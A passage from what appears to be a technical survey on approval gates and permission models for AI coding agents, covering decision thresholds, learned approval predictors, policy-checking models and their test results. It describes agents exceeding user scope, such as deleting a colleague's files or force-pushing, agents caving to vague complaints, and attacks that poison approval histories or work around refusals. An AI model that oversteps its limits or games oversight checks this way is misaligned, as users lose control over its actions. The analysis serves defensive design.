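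The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. The strongest models lost more confidence in correct work than in incorrect work. In 12.2% of the cases where the code met the requirement (744 of 6,074), the model changed its verdict from "met" to "not met".

It is reasonable for the agent to lose some confidence after a complaint, because real users complain more often when something is wrong. But a complaint without details doesn't help the agent work out which part is at fault. If it lowers its confidence in every part equally, their ranking stays the same, and it may then rewrite code that was already correct.

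Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims before it reads the user's reply, with a probability and the supporting evidence for each. An entry might read "empty input returns an empty list, 0.9, test passed". When the user complains, the agent follows a rule based on this record. If the complaint is vague and the relevant claim has a probability of at least 0.5, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it. The agent changes only the claims whose probability has fallen below 0.5. With the record and the rule, the models wrongly reversed 1 of 6,130 verdicts.

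In a separate test, the five models handled 20 reports and calculations, of which 15 were correct and 5 were flawed. Users objected to all 20, including the correct ones.

| Method | Correct work broken | Flawed work fixed | Work that passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% | 58% |
| Record written after reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% | 65% |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% | 89% |

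The difference between 96% and 92% is one case out of 25. In another test, telling a model to be stubborn also helped it keep correct answers, but made it reject more valid corrections.

The remedy works less well on unfinished code. In coding sessions that mixed mistaken complaints with real bug reports, all four models tested completed fewer tasks when they wrote a record before every reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash's completion rate fell from 57.5% to 40%. Writing the record only when the agent was unsure helped that model fix more of the reported bugs, but all four models still completed fewer tasks than with no record. The samples were small, the users were simulated, and all the models came from one company, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere.

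A developer should store the agent's confidence in the decision log before the reviewer answers and never overwrite it. If the agent states its confidence only after a rejection, the number partly reflects the rejection. A reliability table built from such numbers will make the agent look better at predicting rejections than it is when it proposes an action.

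## Learning from past decisions when to ask

An approval request interrupts the reviewer, so it is worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is acceptable, *L* the harm if an unacceptable action runs, *d* the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the harm from one interruption, in the same units as *L*.

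If the software allows the action without asking, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × *L*.

If it asks, the user bears the cost of the interruption, and an unacceptable action still runs whenever the reviewer misses it. The expected loss is then

*c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Allowing the action is cheaper when the first loss is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* < *c*.

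The left side is the harm that asking would prevent. Solving for *p* shows that the software should allow the action without asking when *p* is above 1 − *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose an unacceptable action does 200 times as much harm as an interruption, so *L* is 200 and *c* is 1. The threshold is 1 − 1/200 = 0.995 for a reviewer who catches every unacceptable action, and 1 − 1/(0.136 × 200) ≈ 0.963 for one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

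The threshold should differ between actions because *L* does. If deleting a production database does 10,000 times as much harm as an interruption, the threshold is about 0.9993 even for the reviewer who catches 13.6%. Few logs can support an estimate that high. If none of *n* carefully checked actions is unacceptable, the true share of unacceptable actions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 80 clean cases to justify a threshold of 0.963, 600 for 0.995 and 4,100 for 0.9993. Ordinary approvals can't replace these checks, since inattentive reviewers approve most bad actions too.

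### Why poor review is expensive

With the lower threshold, the software asks less often only because asking achieves so little. The table shows the cheaper choice for an action with a 98% chance of being acceptable, again with *L* at 200. The 75.8% catch rate comes from the prompt by Hossain and colleagues that stated the consequence of the action.

| Reviewer catches | Cost of interruption | Threshold | Cheaper choice | Expected loss |
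|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.995 | Ask | 1.0 |
| 75.8% | 1 | 0.993 | Ask | 2.0 |
| 75.8% | 2 | 0.987 | Ask | 3.0 |
| 13.6% | 1 | 0.963 | Allow | 4.0 |

With the poor reviewer, the best choice is to stop asking, but the loss is then four times as large as when asking a perfect reviewer. A better prompt lowers the loss even if it takes twice as long to read. A developer who finds that *d* is low can remove prompts or improve them. For actions that could do serious harm, improving them is usually the better choice.

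The two may also help each other. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. If fatigue explains part of that drop, each routine prompt makes people less likely to catch dangerous commands at later prompts, an effect that *c* leaves out.

The software can also block an action without asking, but the user loses something if the action was acceptable. Suppose that loss is 20. With a perfect reviewer, asking is best when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.995. With the reviewer who catches 13.6%, asking is best only when *p* is between about 0.90 and 0.963. The software should block the action when *p* is below that range and allow it when *p* is above.

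### The same rule for code suggestions

The closest published relative of this rule decides when a coding assistant should stay out of the way. GitHub Copilot, in its 2022 version, showed a suggestion in grey text whenever the programmer paused. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a rule for hiding some of them. A suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above

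(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it).

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing takes 30 and editing takes 10, the threshold is 4/20 = 0.20.

These times proved too hard to estimate. The best predictor of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so the researchers instead used a fixed cut-off on the predicted chance of acceptance. A developer of an approval gate will have the same trouble estimating *L* and *c*, and may have to use a few rough classes of harm.

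Mozannar and colleagues trained their predictors on two weeks of Copilot use by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. The first predictor uses only the code and the recent history, so it can rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. If its prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second predictor uses the suggestion as well. On past data, this method could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot would not have generated about half of the hidden suggestions.

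A more aggressive setting hid 52.9% of suggestions. Programmers had rejected 91.3% of those, a slightly lower share than at the milder setting. The remaining 8.7% make up about 4.6% of all suggestions. Since programmers accepted 22.5% of all suggestions, this setting would hide a fifth of the suggestions they accepted, compared with about 6% at the milder setting.

Acceptance also depended on what the programmer was doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of a predictor of acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't contain these labels, so a predictor may count a suggestion as disliked when the programmer was just busy.

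The predictor worked less well for choosing which suggestion to show. Given correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length, it often scored a short fragment highest. When the prompt already included some lines of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the full solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. A short fragment is easy to accept because it contains little that could be wrong.

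A newer version of Copilot includes a minimal form of the filter. Its mistakes do little harm, because a programmer who misses a good suggestion can write the code or request the suggestion with a keyboard shortcut. But if a permission model wrongly allows an action, that action may cause irreversible damage.

### A model of one person's risk tolerance

At an approval gate, the software needs the probability that the user will approve an action, including actions the user may never have seen before. Ou's permission model estimates this probability for a particular user in six steps.

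1. Each action, together with its context, has a hidden number *f* that represents how comfortable the user is with it. The context includes the project, the task and what has happened in the session.
2. The probability of approval is Φ(*f*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An *f* of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives about 98%.
3. Similar actions have similar values of *f*. The model scores the similarity of two cases by multiplying three numbers, for the tool, the context and the time. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.36. Multiplying means that a past decision counts for little if it differs greatly in any one respect.
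4. From the past decisions, the model calculates a best estimate of *f*, called μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The predicted approval probability is Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).
5. The software allows the action if this probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if it is below a lower one, and otherwise asks.
6. Old decisions fade. The time score is exp(−age / λ), so if λ is 500 decisions, one made 500 decisions ago counts 37% as much as a new one.

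The fourth step makes the model cautious about unfamiliar actions. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, the predicted probability is 96%. With the same μ and a σ of 3, it is only 74%, so the agent would probably ask. A tool with no history starts in the ask region.

The third step uses one answer to inform many similar decisions. If a user approves writing to a project's source folder, the model predicts that they are more likely to approve writing to its test folder. If the user rejects a database command that deletes a table, the model predicts that they are less likely to approve one that empties a table. This step uses a Gaussian process, a standard way to estimate an unknown function from scattered observations.

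No public dataset records one person's decisions about an agent over time, so Ou tested the model on a simulated supervisor. The simulation had 18 tools, 8 levels of sensitivity and 7 kinds of task. Over 1,500 decisions, the supervisor gradually became more trusting, then abruptly lost that trust halfway through. After learning from 560 decisions, the model handled 68% of the next 490 automatically, with 97.3% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. A simpler model that learned about each tool separately decided everything automatically but was right only 69% of the time.

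The simulated supervisor answered 508 questions over the last 940 decisions. Asking every time would have required about 1.8 times as many. This comparison excludes the learning phase, when questions are most frequent. The share of decisions made without a question was also below the 85–90% automatic approval that Ou expected as the model learned.

The probabilities were less reliable than the decisions, with a calibration error of 0.19. They were mostly too low, which leads to unnecessary questions rather than dangerous approvals. But applying the threshold rule requires telling 0.963 from 0.995, and these probabilities are far too inaccurate for that. Ou avoids the problem by choosing one pair of thresholds that keeps false allows under a limit, but the same pair then applies to both a file edit and a database deletion.

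Asking the same number of questions at random gave slightly better accuracy than using the ask region, which was also meant to make learning efficient by directing questions to cases where the model was unsure. Ou repeated the comparison with a supervisor whose tolerance never reset, and random questions still did better, with 83.9% accuracy against 80.6%, although the size of the gap varies between runs. The sudden loss of trust therefore can't be the whole explanation. Once the model becomes confident about a kind of action, it stops asking about it, so it gets no feedback to correct that confidence when it is misplaced.

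The threshold rule has the same problem. It counts only the harm that a question might prevent now, not what the answer would teach the model about later actions. A small random audit corrects for this with little effort from the user. If an agent takes a certain kind of action 20 times a day and a random 5% are reviewed, the user gets about one question a day, and the agent will usually learn within a few days that the user has changed their mind.

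### Predicting real people's decisions

Real people are harder to predict than a simulated supervisor, and some are much harder than others. The best older evidence comes from *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, in which Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 Android users in 2016 for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed an app's latest access to data such as location or text messages. Users said they would have denied access 60% of the time.

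Newer versions of Android asked once for each combination of app and permission, then reused the answer. That policy would have matched about 84% of the users' later answers. The researchers trained a classifier on other users' answers and then added the new user's own. Its inputs also included whether the app was visible on the screen and which app the user had open. After 12 prompts, its median accuracy was 96.8%.

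That figure combines two groups of users with very different results. Just over half of users either allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, and the classifier predicted their decisions almost perfectly after six prompts. The rest changed their answers with the circumstances, for example by denying location data to a map app running in the background. For them, reusing the first answer was right only 64% of the time. The classifier cut those errors by 43%, which implies an accuracy of about 80%.

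Denying a request also had no consequences, because the phone never withheld any data. People might deny fewer requests if a denial stopped an app from working.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea for agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools. For example, a participant might decide whether a flight-booking tool could have their passport number. Participants could choose to always share, share this once, refuse this once or never share.

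The predictor first uses collaborative filtering, a method common in film and shopping recommendations, to find people with similar past answers and suggest what the user would choose. A language model then combines these suggestions with the user's own past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy to predict the user's answer, with a confidence score.

| Past decisions available | Accuracy |
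|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| From 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7% |
| From 4 to 16 tasks | 85.1% |
| From 4 to 16 tasks, high-confidence predictions only | 94.4% |

A few past decisions helped the predictor a great deal. But 69% of the recorded answers were "always share", so a program that always shared would have beaten the predictor with no history. The 94.4% figure applies to only 25.9% of requests, so the user must still decide the other three-quarters. Even at 85.1%, the predictor would have made serious mistakes, sharing 15.2% of the data that people wanted never to share.

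The test also left out every "just this once" answer, and these made up more than half of all answers. People who gave them didn't want to set a standing rule, and their choices are probably harder to predict. Accuracy was also lower for some of the most sensitive data. It was 100% for hobbies but only 59% for payment details, mostly because the predictor withheld details that the user would have shared.

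### What accuracy means when users are inattentive

In all these tests, a prediction counts as accurate if it matches what the user said. If users approve bad actions without noticing, an accurate model will approve them too.

In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and reviewers approve 86.4% of the dangerous requests and 97% of the safe ones. A program that allows everything agrees with the reviewers 96.9% of the time, while a perfect permission model, which blocks exactly the 50 dangerous requests, agrees with them 96.6% of the time. A developer who measured accuracy by agreement with the reviewers would therefore choose the program that allows everything.

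A model trained to imitate reviewers can let through more dangerous commands than the reviewers did. Suppose it learns that people approve this kind of dangerous command 86.4% of the time, and the software allows any command with a predicted approval rate above 85%. The software will then allow all of these commands, including the 13.6% that reviewers would have stopped.

Participants in the data-access study made mistakes that a predictor could learn. Some requests included data the tool didn't need, and when participants wrongly judged such data necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat standing answers as correct by definition, so a predictor that copied these mistakes would score well.

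A developer should therefore also test a permission model on carefully judged cases, and report separately how many unacceptable actions it allows and how many acceptable ones it blocks.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

A person can also supervise an agent without approving each action in advance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that choose among four levels of autonomy and learn the best one for each situation from people's approvals and overrides. The costs in the table come from a later driving simulation in *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022).

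| Level | What happens | Cost to the person | Extra cost if the person objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does the task | 10 | None |
| 1 | The robot asks before acting | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | The robot acts while the person watches | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | The robot acts alone | 0 | Nobody is there to object |

The robot estimates how often the person would object and plans to finish its task with the lowest expected penalty. If the chance of an objection is *x*, the expected penalty is 2 + 3*x* for asking and 1 + 10*x* for acting under supervision, ignoring the penalty for finding another action after a refusal. Acting under supervision therefore has the lower penalty when *x* is below 1/7, or about 14%. For a coding agent, level 2 is like working with a user who lets the agent work and interrupts it when something goes wrong.

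The robot must get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that its current limits forbid, a rule the researchers call gated exploration. In a simulation of a robot delivering packages on a campus, the robot asked for approval before 45.8% of its actions on the first trip. By the hundredth trip, it no longer asked at all. After 150 trips and about 275 human responses, it did 87.5% of actions alone and handed the rest to a person.

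Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on the best level if the person's answers are consistent and stable and every situation keeps coming up. But they define the best level by what the person would approve or override, so a person who overestimates the robot will teach it to act alone where it shouldn't. Inconsistent answers also slow the learning. In the driving simulation, a simulated person with a consistency of 0.8 had to give about twice as many responses as one with 0.9.

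Answers that look inconsistent may follow a pattern the robot can't see. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that gets permission for half of its requests to open closed doors. Once it also records the size of the door, it may find that people always approve light doors and never approve heavy ones. Their method identifies situations that have come up at least 30 times but in which the robot still can't predict the answer. It then searches the unused sensor data for a detail that correlates with the answers, and keeps that detail only if it improves predictions on separate data.

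The same method could help a coding agent. A user who rejects half of all `git push` requests may be approving every push to a test branch and rejecting every push to the main one. But the method assumes that people answer carefully, apart from a little noise. Approvals given by reflex also look random, and no missing detail will explain them. The check on separate data matters because, with enough details to search, some will match random answers by chance.

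### How learned permissions fail

A model that learns from approvals has to generalise, and it can do so from harmless cases to harmful ones. The commands `rm -rf dist/` and `rm -rf data/` share a tool, a project and almost all of their text. The first is routine, while the second may delete the only copy of a customer's records. If the model measures similarity mainly by wording, a hundred approvals of the first will make it more likely to allow the second without asking.

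Ou suggests considering reversibility when measuring how similar two actions are, which would help if the software can tell which actions are reversible. Basich and colleagues were stricter in their simulation of a car passing an obstacle. Permission to edge into the opposite lane when an oncoming vehicle was far away didn't change the car's estimate for any other distance. The car learned more slowly, but it couldn't apply an approval given in a safe situation to a dangerous one. Developers could let approvals generalise widely for file edits but not at all for deletions, payments and access to passwords. For those three, checking each action against a written policy may work better than predicting approval.

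Permissions can also outlast the reasons for them. This is a form of the selective-labels problem, since the user no longer sees the actions the software allows. It affects robots at level 3 as much as Ou's model. Giving old decisions less weight helps only if the model's confidence falls far enough for the software to ask again, whereas random audits don't depend on the model's confidence. A developer can also make permissions expire when circumstances change, for example when the agent gets a new model version or starts work on a project with real customer data.

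When a new user has no history, an agent can predict their decisions from those of other users. This worked poorly on Android phones, where other users' decisions alone gave a median accuracy of 66.6% for a new user, and only 56% for users who varied their answers. In the data-access study, collaborative filtering by itself reached 83.3%, but it could also draw on each person's own past answers. Wu and colleagues found that the language model tended to follow collaborative filtering's suggestions even when they were wrong. Even users with the same tolerance for risk may face different risks, since a command that is harmless in a hobby project could take down a company's website. A cautious compromise is for the agent to ask when other users have rejected an action, but to skip a question because others approved only if the action can do little harm.

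Finally, an attacker who can influence what the agent proposes, perhaps through instructions hidden in a document, could try to build up a record of approvals that makes a later harmful request look routine. Wijesekera and colleagues recognised that an attacker might pollute the training data in this way but didn't test it. They did test whether an app could evade their classifier by choosing when to ask for data, and found no conclusive evidence that it could.

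Developers can make such an attack harder by capping how much any one session contributes to the model and excluding decisions made after the agent has read untrusted content. The agent should always ask before taking the most harmful kinds of action, however good the record looks. It must also be unable to edit the decision log, since it could otherwise grant itself permission.

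## Checking actions against a written policy instead of imitating approvals

A permission model trained to predict approvals learns reviewers' mistakes along with their preferences. In 2026, the makers of Claude Code, Codex and Kiro instead began using a separate language model that compares a proposed action with written rules and the user's request, then decides whether the action may run. Anthropic and OpenAI use past decisions mainly to test this model.

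### What each product checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's rules apply first. The software then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project. The permission model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding.

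The permission model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the permission model into a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's instructions.

In Codex, Auto-review handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model also receives tool results and can run its own read-only checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, all of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review refused 7, after which the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

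Kiro's "Approve for me" sends an action to a model only if no stored rule covers it. During one week of use inside Amazon, rules covered about 70% of actions. Of the rest, the model sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Giri and Raina don't report how many unsafe actions the model allowed.

| Product | When a person still decides | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | A stored rule requires it, or the model has blocked 3 actions in a row or 20 in the session | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route |
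| Codex, Auto-review | The agent finds no safer route and asks | The agent must not seek the same result by a workaround; the turn ends after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Kiro, "Approve for me" | A stored rule requires it, the model is unsure, or 3 steps in a row contained a blocked action | The action doesn't run |

Letting the agent continue after a refusal makes a needless block less disruptive, because the agent often only has to retry once instead of interrupting the user. But it also gives the agent more chances to find an action that the permission model will wrongly allow, which is a good reason to limit how many refusals the agent can get before it has to stop.

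### How the log enters the tests

A permission model can block an acceptable action or allow an unacceptable one. To measure needless blocks, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, each of which an employee had rejected or someone had flagged later. Auto mode allowed about 9 of these (17%).

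On its own, the quick first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the slower second check removed most of the needless blocks but let more overreaching actions through.

The 17% miss rate (9 of 52 cases) is only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The test can rule out a nearly perfect permission model, but it can't reliably show whether a new version with 5 misses is better. It also can't give separate rates for deletions, leaks and other kinds of harm. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 cases.

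A larger sample chosen the same way would still omit the kinds of harm that both employees and later checks overlook. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the quick check, so auto mode may do worse on new cases.

OpenAI used its log to test Auto-review for needless refusals. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that needless refusals are rare, but it doesn't show whether Auto-review blocks the requests it should, because a program that approved everything would score 100%.

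OpenAI used partly synthetic cases to test Auto-review on dangerous actions, because its ordinary traffic contained too few rare and harmful situations. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request. However, synthetic cases can only cover dangers that someone thought of.

### Results after launch

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% (937 of 1,053). Auto mode's block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

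In the same study, having these testers check every command alongside auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic's comparison of sessions flagged by its safety systems is harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But the manual sessions may have included riskier work, because users generally choose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

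The way sessions are flagged could also produce the gap. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 6. If they also flag 89 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto mode sessions, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions is 6/95 = 6.3% in manual mode and 6/250 = 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. A better comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

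Two outside companies tested these systems with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the system, the miss rate across those attacks and a separate hidden set fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but recent Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence of auto mode's effect. Auto-review had a clearer effect in the same evaluation, where it cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

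### Mistaking an earlier approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its own tests, the permission model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. Sometimes it treated a vague request, such as to clean up a pull request, as permission for a force push, which can overwrite shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

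The products now define consent more narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too general because it doesn't name the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it should last. In Codex, overriding a refusal approves that exact action for one retry, and Auto-review can still refuse the retry.

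This matters for models such as Ou's, which treat approval of one action as evidence that the user will approve similar ones. Such a model may predict the user's answer well, but software that acts on the prediction is still acting without the user's consent. That hardly matters for a file edit that takes seconds to undo, but it does for a force push, which can be much harder to reverse.

A developer can reduce this risk by storing what each approval covered, including the exact action, its target and how long the permission lasts. In Kiro, users choose the scope when they create a lasting rule. Kiro's *Permissions* gives the example of `git stash pop`, which restores changes that the user had set aside. The user can allow only that command, all `git stash` commands or all `git` commands. The last choice would also allow a force push, so a user who picks it by reflex permits far more than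 the command in the prompt.

### When nobody has stated the rule

Sometimes neither the request nor the policy specifies what is off limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague tasks and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were very different. The miss rate was high partly because the permission model never reviewed file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, its miss rate was 70.3%.

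*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to investigate why Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved so many actions outside the intended scope. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent includes a colleague's files in the deletion, and the permission model approves it. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results.

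The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as the owner and project whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Needless blocks, original request | Needless blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
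| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter permission model normally has fewer misses but more needless blocks. A stronger model did not consistently help. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so the sentence helped the agents as well as the permission models.

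These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Real users may forget a limit or state it wrongly. The rates are also noisy, since the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions.

Stating the limits didn't remove every error. Auto-review rated most of the remaining out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved some that it rated as only moderately risky. A policy therefore needs to state whether low risk is enough to approve an action without permission. Permission models may also need information about what a command refers to. When a command cancelled a job by its number, models without tool results often couldn't identify the job's owner. With the limits stated, adding tool results cut misses on these cancellations from 60% to 4%, but it also exposed the models to any hostile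 text in those results.

Even a request that names the exact command may be unsafe to follow. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had asked for but that did hidden damage, overwriting source code in one task and deleting database tables in the other. A different permission model blocked both commands after receiving a short report of what each had done in a sandbox.

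### Writing rules that a model can apply

A short rule often leaves difficult cases undecided. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with 2,643 invented tool calls and rules such as "permanently deletes data". Most of the models tested were decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text.

With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of hazards but raised a false alarm on 30.6% of harmless actions. The false alarm rate was high partly because the model checked every action against 23 rules, and a false alarm on any one of them was enough to interrupt the user. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, detection rose to 98.2% and false alarms fell to 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models in this comparison.

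Beno works for a company that sells this kind of permission check. Language models wrote and labelled the cases, and the models that wrote the examples had the same rulebook as the labelling model. Some of the improvement therefore came from showing the tested models where the labels put the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. A developer would also want the examples to do this in a real product.

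A decision log is a good source of examples for a written policy. If a user approves `rm -rf dist/` and rejects `rm -rf data/`, the pair shows what a rule about deletion should allow and what it should forbid. Someone should check both decisions before they are used, because a careless approval would teach the model the wrong boundary.

### Execute, ask or refuse

A model that can only allow or block has no good answer when an action may be fine but the user's wishes are unclear. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. It gives each choice a probability: *p*(execute), *p*(ask) and *p*(refuse). If refusing is the most probable, the action doesn't run. Otherwise, the software calculates

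*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and runs the action if *q* is at least a threshold τ. If *q* is lower, it asks.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, so *q* = 0.55/0.90 ≈ 0.61. The threshold τ that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The software would therefore ask before taking this action in the password manager but not in the ticketing system. Changing τ never turns a refusal into permission.

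The small model chose correctly in 91.0% of test cases, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models tested. It ran 5.0% of the actions it should have asked about, and asked needlessly about 5.1% of those it should have run. Part of the gap arises because the general models weren't trained on the researchers' labelling scheme. On an email service absent from the training data, the small model's lead shrank to 4.6 percentage points (85.4% against 80.8%), and it asked needlessly about 16.5% of the actions it should have run.

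Chen and colleagues also added written notes about the user's attitude to risk. A cautious user might want to confirm every irreversible change, while a more relaxed one might have approved a routine task in advance. In test cases where the note changed the correct answer, the small model was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The users were invented and their notes stated the relevant preference clearly, so real preferences will probably be harder to apply. Still, the result suggests that a permission model can adapt to a person without learning to copy every approval they give.

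### Combining rules with the log

Learning from approvals takes little extra effort, because users produce the labels as they work, and it can pick up preferences that nobody would think to write down. Written rules protect a new user from the first action, anyone can read and correct them, and repeated careless approvals don't weaken them. But the vendor's default rules can't include limits that exist only in the user's head, and such limits caused most of the misses that Yang and colleagues studied. Actions that could do serious harm should be checked against written rules rather than judged from past approvals.

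A combined system could work as follows.

1. Rules that no approval can override block the worst actions. Auto mode has a category like this for sending code or secrets to outside destinations.
2. At the start of a task, the agent proposes its limits in a sentence or two, using the request and the user's past corrections. The user confirms or edits them.
3. A permission model compares each action with the rules and these limits, then chooses to execute, ask or refuse.
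4. A predictor trained on the user's decisions can replace a question with permission, but only for reversible actions. It can't change a refusal.
5. Developers use the results of random audits to correct the rules.

Claude Code already has a limited way to draft rules from past work. The command `/auto-mode-setup` reads the project's files and the commands from recent sessions, then proposes a list of trusted servers and storage locations. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit single entries afterwards. A user who accepts the draft without reading it could turn an earlier mistake, such as an upload to the wrong server, into a lasting permission.

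If repeated requests are harmless, changing the sandbox may be better than changing the permission model. OpenAI recommends adding narrow permissions for common safe work instead of teaching Auto-review to keep approving the same requests. It also suggests using Codex to analyse past review records before changing the policy.

Developers should divide the carefully checked cases into two groups, one for improving the rules and one for testing them. Once a rejected action has become an example in a rule, the permission model's success on that action no longer shows how well it will handle new actions.

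## Training the agent on user decisions, and how it learns to avoid penalties

A permission model can block a bad action, but the agent will go on proposing it. To change what the agent proposes, a developer has to train it, using each decision in the log to adjust the agent's weights slightly. The three main ways to do this treat rejections very differently.

| Method | After an approval | After a rejection |
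|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Makes the action more probable | Drops the record, or copies the action with less weight |
| Training on single labels (KTO) | Makes the action more probable, up to a limit | Makes the action less probable, up to a limit |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes the action more probable, in proportion to the reward | Makes the action less probable, in proportion to the penalty, then collects reactions to the new behaviour |

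None of these specifies what the agent should do instead. Probabilities add up to 1, so making a rejected `git push` less probable makes some other action more probable. The agent might merge a colleague's changes first, or run a deployment script that needs no approval.

### What imitation does with a rejection

Training an agent to copy approved actions while discarding rejected ones can make it worse. Alibaba's Qwen Team tested this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using records of senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. The records contain about 126,000 sessions and 536,000 rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's complete response. A language model labelled each round by what the user wrote next, so a reply such as "No, revert it" made the round negative.

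Excluding the messages that opened a task, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. In conversation, satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. At an approval gate the proportions are reversed, because users have to approve actions to get anything done.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate the assistant, giving the negative rounds different weights. The scores are averages over three coding benchmarks.

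| Weight on negative rounds | Tasks solved |
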